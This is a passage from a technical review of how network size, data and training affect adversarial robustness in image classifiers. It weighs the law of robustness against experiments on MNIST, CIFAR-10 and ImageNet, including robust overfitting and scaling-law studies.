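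The law also requires label noise, and MNIST has little. Bubeck and Sellke propose counting as noise the couple of percent of images that reasonably good models misclassify without an attack. But the number of parameters needed for an exact fit also scales with σ², which their range leaves out. If 2% of labels of +1 and −1 are wrong, σ² is about 0.08, and with L = 1 the range falls to between 70,000 and 700,000 parameters. This range includes the jump, but σ² is chosen as loosely as the dimension.

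The theorem is about ℓ2 distances, while the experiment used ℓ∞ attacks. The comparison also has to use robust test error in place of training error and the Lipschitz constant, a substitution that probably does less harm on MNIST than it would elsewhere.

Depending on these choices, the predicted number of parameters ranges from 70,000 to 47 million. So the MNIST experiment doesn't contradict the law, but I would not count it as confirmation that robustness requires d times as many parameters.

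In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small convolutional networks with roughly 10⁴ to 10⁶ parameters on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images. The average of ordinary and robust test accuracy rose with size and then levelled off, which Borji sees as support for the law. However, the networks had only ordinary training. Part of the rise also came from better ordinary accuracy, and the relation was weaker after Borji divided by each network's ordinary accuracy. The study didn't measure robust training error or Lipschitz constants, so it can't test the law directly.

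### Robust overfitting

On harder datasets, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust training error and robust test error during long runs of adversarial training. The robust training error kept falling. The robust test error fell at first, usually dropped again when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) first decreased, and then rose for the rest of the run. They named this robust overfitting. The table gives test errors in percent at the point in training with the lowest robust test error and at the end of training.

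| Dataset and attack | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Ordinary error, best | Ordinary error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

The final figures for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fluctuate by about 9 points for robust error and 14 for ordinary error. In the other four rows, ordinary test error fell slightly while robust test error rose. One would expect this pattern if the networks were memorizing attacked training images on top of a classifier that already worked on ordinary inputs, as in Li and Li's construction, but it doesn't prove that they were.

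On CIFAR-10, early stopping reduced the robust error from 51.4% to 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that weights accuracy and stability separately. The TRADES result also relied on early stopping, and when Rice and colleagues ran the method to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Choosing the stopping point on the test set biases the measured error downward, but the effect here was small. For a smaller network, choosing it on 1,000 held-out training images gave a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point on the test set.

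Other remedies did worse when training ran to the end. With the same smaller network, weight penalties left final robust errors of 53% to 55%, and two ways of altering the training images left about 49%. Only adding another 500,000 images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, clearly improved on early stopping. It lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%, but the error varied so much late in training that stopping at the right time still mattered.

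Bubeck and Sellke cite these results as confirmation that stopping at the noise level can avoid the need for a large model. I think this overstates the evidence, because Rice and colleagues didn't stop at a noise level, and early stopping didn't make small networks as good as large ones. The results do show that robust test error depends on more than p. The best and final networks have the same n, d and p, but their robust test errors differ by eight points on CIFAR-10, which a bound that depends only on those three numbers can't explain.

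### Wider networks

Rice and colleagues varied the width of a network on CIFAR-10 and found that wider networks did not overfit more, even though adding parameters, like training for longer, helps a network fit its data. As width increased, robust test error at the end of training showed double descent, and the best error during training kept falling. Robust overfitting still occurred at every width, with the final error significantly higher than the best.

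In some other experiments, widening the network eventually stopped helping. The training method in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) gives a guaranteed upper bound on robust error instead of an estimate from attacks. On MNIST with r = 0.1, doubling the width four times changed the bound on robust test error from 6.51% to 5.46%, 4.94%, 4.79% and then 5.27%. The paper attributes the rise to overfitting. Each increase in depth tried lowered the bound, which reached 4.20%.

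Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measure separately how often a network classifies the original image correctly and how often its prediction stays the same throughout the perturbation ball. They call the second share perturbation stability. TRADES, which they used for most of their experiments, minimizes

$$\text{ordinary loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{(a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack)},$$

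so a larger λ puts more emphasis on stability. The table shows their test results in percent on CIFAR-10, for 34-layer networks of three widths.

| Width | Ordinary accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust accuracy, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 | 9 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 12 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 | 18 | 56.4 |

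At λ = 6, a value that earlier work had tuned on a smaller network, doubling the width from 5 to 10 slightly lowered robust accuracy, but the drop is within the variation between runs. With λ tuned for each width, the widest network performed best, so a study that keeps the training settings fixed can underestimate larger networks. The gain from width also shrinks quickly. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so going from width 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 25 and adds 7.6 points, while going from 5 to 10 multiplies it by about 4 and adds 0.8.

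Wu, Chen and colleagues explain the loss of stability with a theorem about very wide networks near their random starting point. For m neurons per layer and H layers, the slope of the loss near an input is at most of order √(mH). They conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable, but a growing upper bound doesn't show that the slope itself grows. Their measurements during adversarial training are better evidence, because their estimates of the steepest slope near the training images were generally larger for wider networks. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which doesn't imply that training will find the smoothest fit.

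On ImageNet, the effect of network size also depends on the training attack. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest of three networks of the same type reached a robust test accuracy of only 43.78% when trained with a one-step attack, which on its own would have looked like evidence against larger networks. With a two-step attack, its accuracy rose to 47.60%, higher than that of the middle-sized network.

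### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) links the late rise in robust test error to a change in the features the network uses. Some features help identify several classes. Wheels, for instance, suggest a car or a truck. Early in training, wheels help the network rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. Later, when the robust training loss is already small, a wheel in a picture of a car also raises the score for "truck", which adds to the loss. The network can therefore lower its training loss further by relying less on wheels, even though wheels help it classify new images under attack.

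To measure how much classes share features, Wei and colleagues multiplied each feature in the network's last layer by its weight in the score for the correct class. They averaged these products over the attacked test images of each class to get one vector per class, then computed the cosine between pairs of vectors. A higher cosine means the two classes share more. On CIFAR-10, sharing increased until robust test accuracy peaked at pass 108 of 200 through the data, and then both declined. They found the same pattern for other datasets, networks and norms.

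Training on soft labels, which give some probability to similar classes, removes much of the pressure to drop shared features. With soft labels from a second network, feature sharing hardly declined and robust overfitting was milder. This fits the explanation, but soft labels also change other things about training. The decline in sharing may also be a side effect of memorizing training images, which Wei and colleagues think happens at the same stage. Their evidence is mostly correlational, and nobody has yet shown how much of the rise in robust error the lost features account for.

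### Scaling laws

Most of the later progress on CIFAR-10 came with generated training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images from diffusion models and similar generators. Unlike the earlier work, they varied p and n separately. For images of a given quality, the test loss (a mix of ordinary and attacked performance) closely followed

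$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}+E,$$

where they fitted the constants to the results. The first term is the cost of having too few parameters, the second the cost of having too few images, and E remains however large both become. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is a concurrent study of the same kind of law.

Training compute is proportional to pn, and each pairing of a parameter with an image takes about 1,300 times as much compute as each pairing of a parameter with a token in ordinary language-model training. For good images, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the best way to use more compute is to increase p and n at nearly the same rate, as the 0.48 and 0.52 powers of compute. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, at the best allocation, about 48% of the loss above E comes from limited model size and 52%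 from limited data.

Network size and the number of training images can also be traded for one another fairly easily. A network half the best size needs about 2.2 times as many images to reach the same loss, but only about 10% more compute. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Using the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with 79 million parameters and more images. Their best network reached 73.71% with more compute, about 365 million parameters (extrapolating from their other network sizes) and 300 million different generated images. All three accuracies are under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

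Image quality matters about as much as quantity. At 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times the compute of their largest run, one version of the law predicts that perfect images would lower the loss by 0.08, and unlimited parameters and images of existing quality by 0.05. Another version predicts 0.07 and 0.08. Prach and Lampert report a similar dependence between size and data for networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. More generated images helped, but the gains eventually shrank when network size was fixed.

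These results are of limited use for judging theories of interpolation. In the runs behind the scaling law, the networks saw nearly every image only once, so they had little chance to memorize the attacked images. The best network also had only slightly more than one parameter per generated image. A smooth fit to noisy labels would take about nd parameters, which for d = 3,072 is about 9 × 10¹¹, some 2,500 times as many as that network had. The most robust of these networks are therefore far below that number, and they also don't fit their training labels exactly.

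### Attacks that change the right answer

The scaling law predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect images. This is a long extrapolation, but Bartoldson and colleagues found an independent reason to expect a limit. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify those 2,629, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some of the invalid images looked like another class. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right.

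Three researchers are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network, not the people. Still, the result limits what can be concluded from the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. Images of different classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a robust classifier of the dataset to exist at r = 8/255. But even if the dataset has no horse within reach of a deer, a small change to the deer could make it stop looking like a deer. If people's judgements define the right labels, the classes of all possible images may overlap under this attack, and then no classifier can have zero robust test error.

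Leaving out the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid images. If so, adversarial training has some label noise even when every original label is correct, and a network that fits all its attacked training images also fits that noise.

### How much came from size

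RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists its results as of July 2026, when the newest entry was from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network had 75.28% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. It classified 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, 5.9 percentage points less than the best ordinary network. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% robust accuracy on a weaker test. On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy was 62.12% against attacks of size 4/255.

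The table shows what individual ingredients contributed in some comparisons on CIFAR-10. The first three rows come from Wu, Chen and colleagues, the next two come from Bartoldson and colleagues, and the last combines Bartoldson and colleagues' best result with the top entry in Bunzel's list. The first row uses projected gradient descent, and the others use AutoAttack.

| What changed | Robust test accuracy |
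|---|---|
| Four times the weights, same data | 55.6% to 56.4% |
| Extra unlabelled images, slightly smaller network | 54.7% to 60.0% |
| Four times the weights, with the extra images | 60.0% to 61.8% |
| Less than a third of the parameters, more images, same compute | 70.7% to 71.6% |
| More parameters, images and compute | 70.7% to 73.7% |
| A processing step after training, same architecture | 73.7% to 75.3% |

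At these sizes, extra data made a larger difference than extra parameters, and the extra parameters seem to have helped more once there was more data. These effects can't be separated in the fifth row, where everything grew together, or in the leaderboard as a whole, where architecture, training method, data and size all changed between 2017 and 2024.

### The ImageNet prediction

Bubeck and Sellke suggested that good robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet because networks were too small. They took n to be 14 million images and the effective dimension to be roughly 100 times smaller than the 200,000 numbers in an image, and estimated that a robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robust networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹.

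The most robust ImageNet network on the leaderboard is a Swin-L with about 200 million parameters, 50 to 500 times fewer than predicted. Its accuracy under attack is 62%, which is too low to refute the prediction. But it is a large improvement on the 37% that Rice and colleagues got at best in 2020, at the same attack radius, from a network about an eighth of the size. Architecture and training also changed in between, so the improvement can't all be attributed to size, and it came with far fewer than 10¹⁰ parameters.

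The prediction is also very uncertain. It can range from 50 million to 100 billion parameters, which gives little guidance on how large a network to train. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension of ImageNet, which would give 560 million parameters instead of tens of billions. That figure assumes 14 million training images, but the benchmark version of ImageNet has 1.28 million, which would lower it to about 50 million parameters. By that figure, robust networks passed the threshold years ago.

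### Which theories fit

The evidence fits reasonably well with theories in which robustness needs more data, such as that of Schmidt and colleagues, though it doesn't confirm their particular rates. It gives less support to the idea that extra width is itself harmful. Hassani and Javanmard's curves for random features rise beyond a finite width, but in deep networks the rise mostly failed to appear or went away when the training settings were adjusted. The increase from 4.79% to 5.27% for provable defences is a small exception.

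Li and colleagues' conjecture that practical networks lack the expressive power for robust generalization is harder to judge. In Bartoldson and colleagues' law, limited network size accounts for about half of the avoidable loss and limited data for the other half. Some of the remaining errors are on images whose labels are no longer right. These results don't seem to show a shortage of expressive power that only an exponentially larger network could fix, but an experiment over a fiftyfold range of sizes couldn't rule that out.

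Robust overfitting is the clearest sign that fitting attacked training images isn't enough for robust generalization. The network that Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had about 37 million parameters. That is enough to fit noisy labels smoothly under the nd rule if the effective dimension is below about 700. The network's robust test error still rose to 51.4% as its robust training error fell.

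Isolating the effect of size would require fixing the training images, tuning the training for each network, and comparing robust test errors at equal robust training error. Rice and colleagues' experiment on width comes closest. It used the same 50,000 training images for every width, and wider networks did better on new images. But a wider network can also fit the attacked training images more closely, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a closer fit from that of a smaller robust generalization gap.
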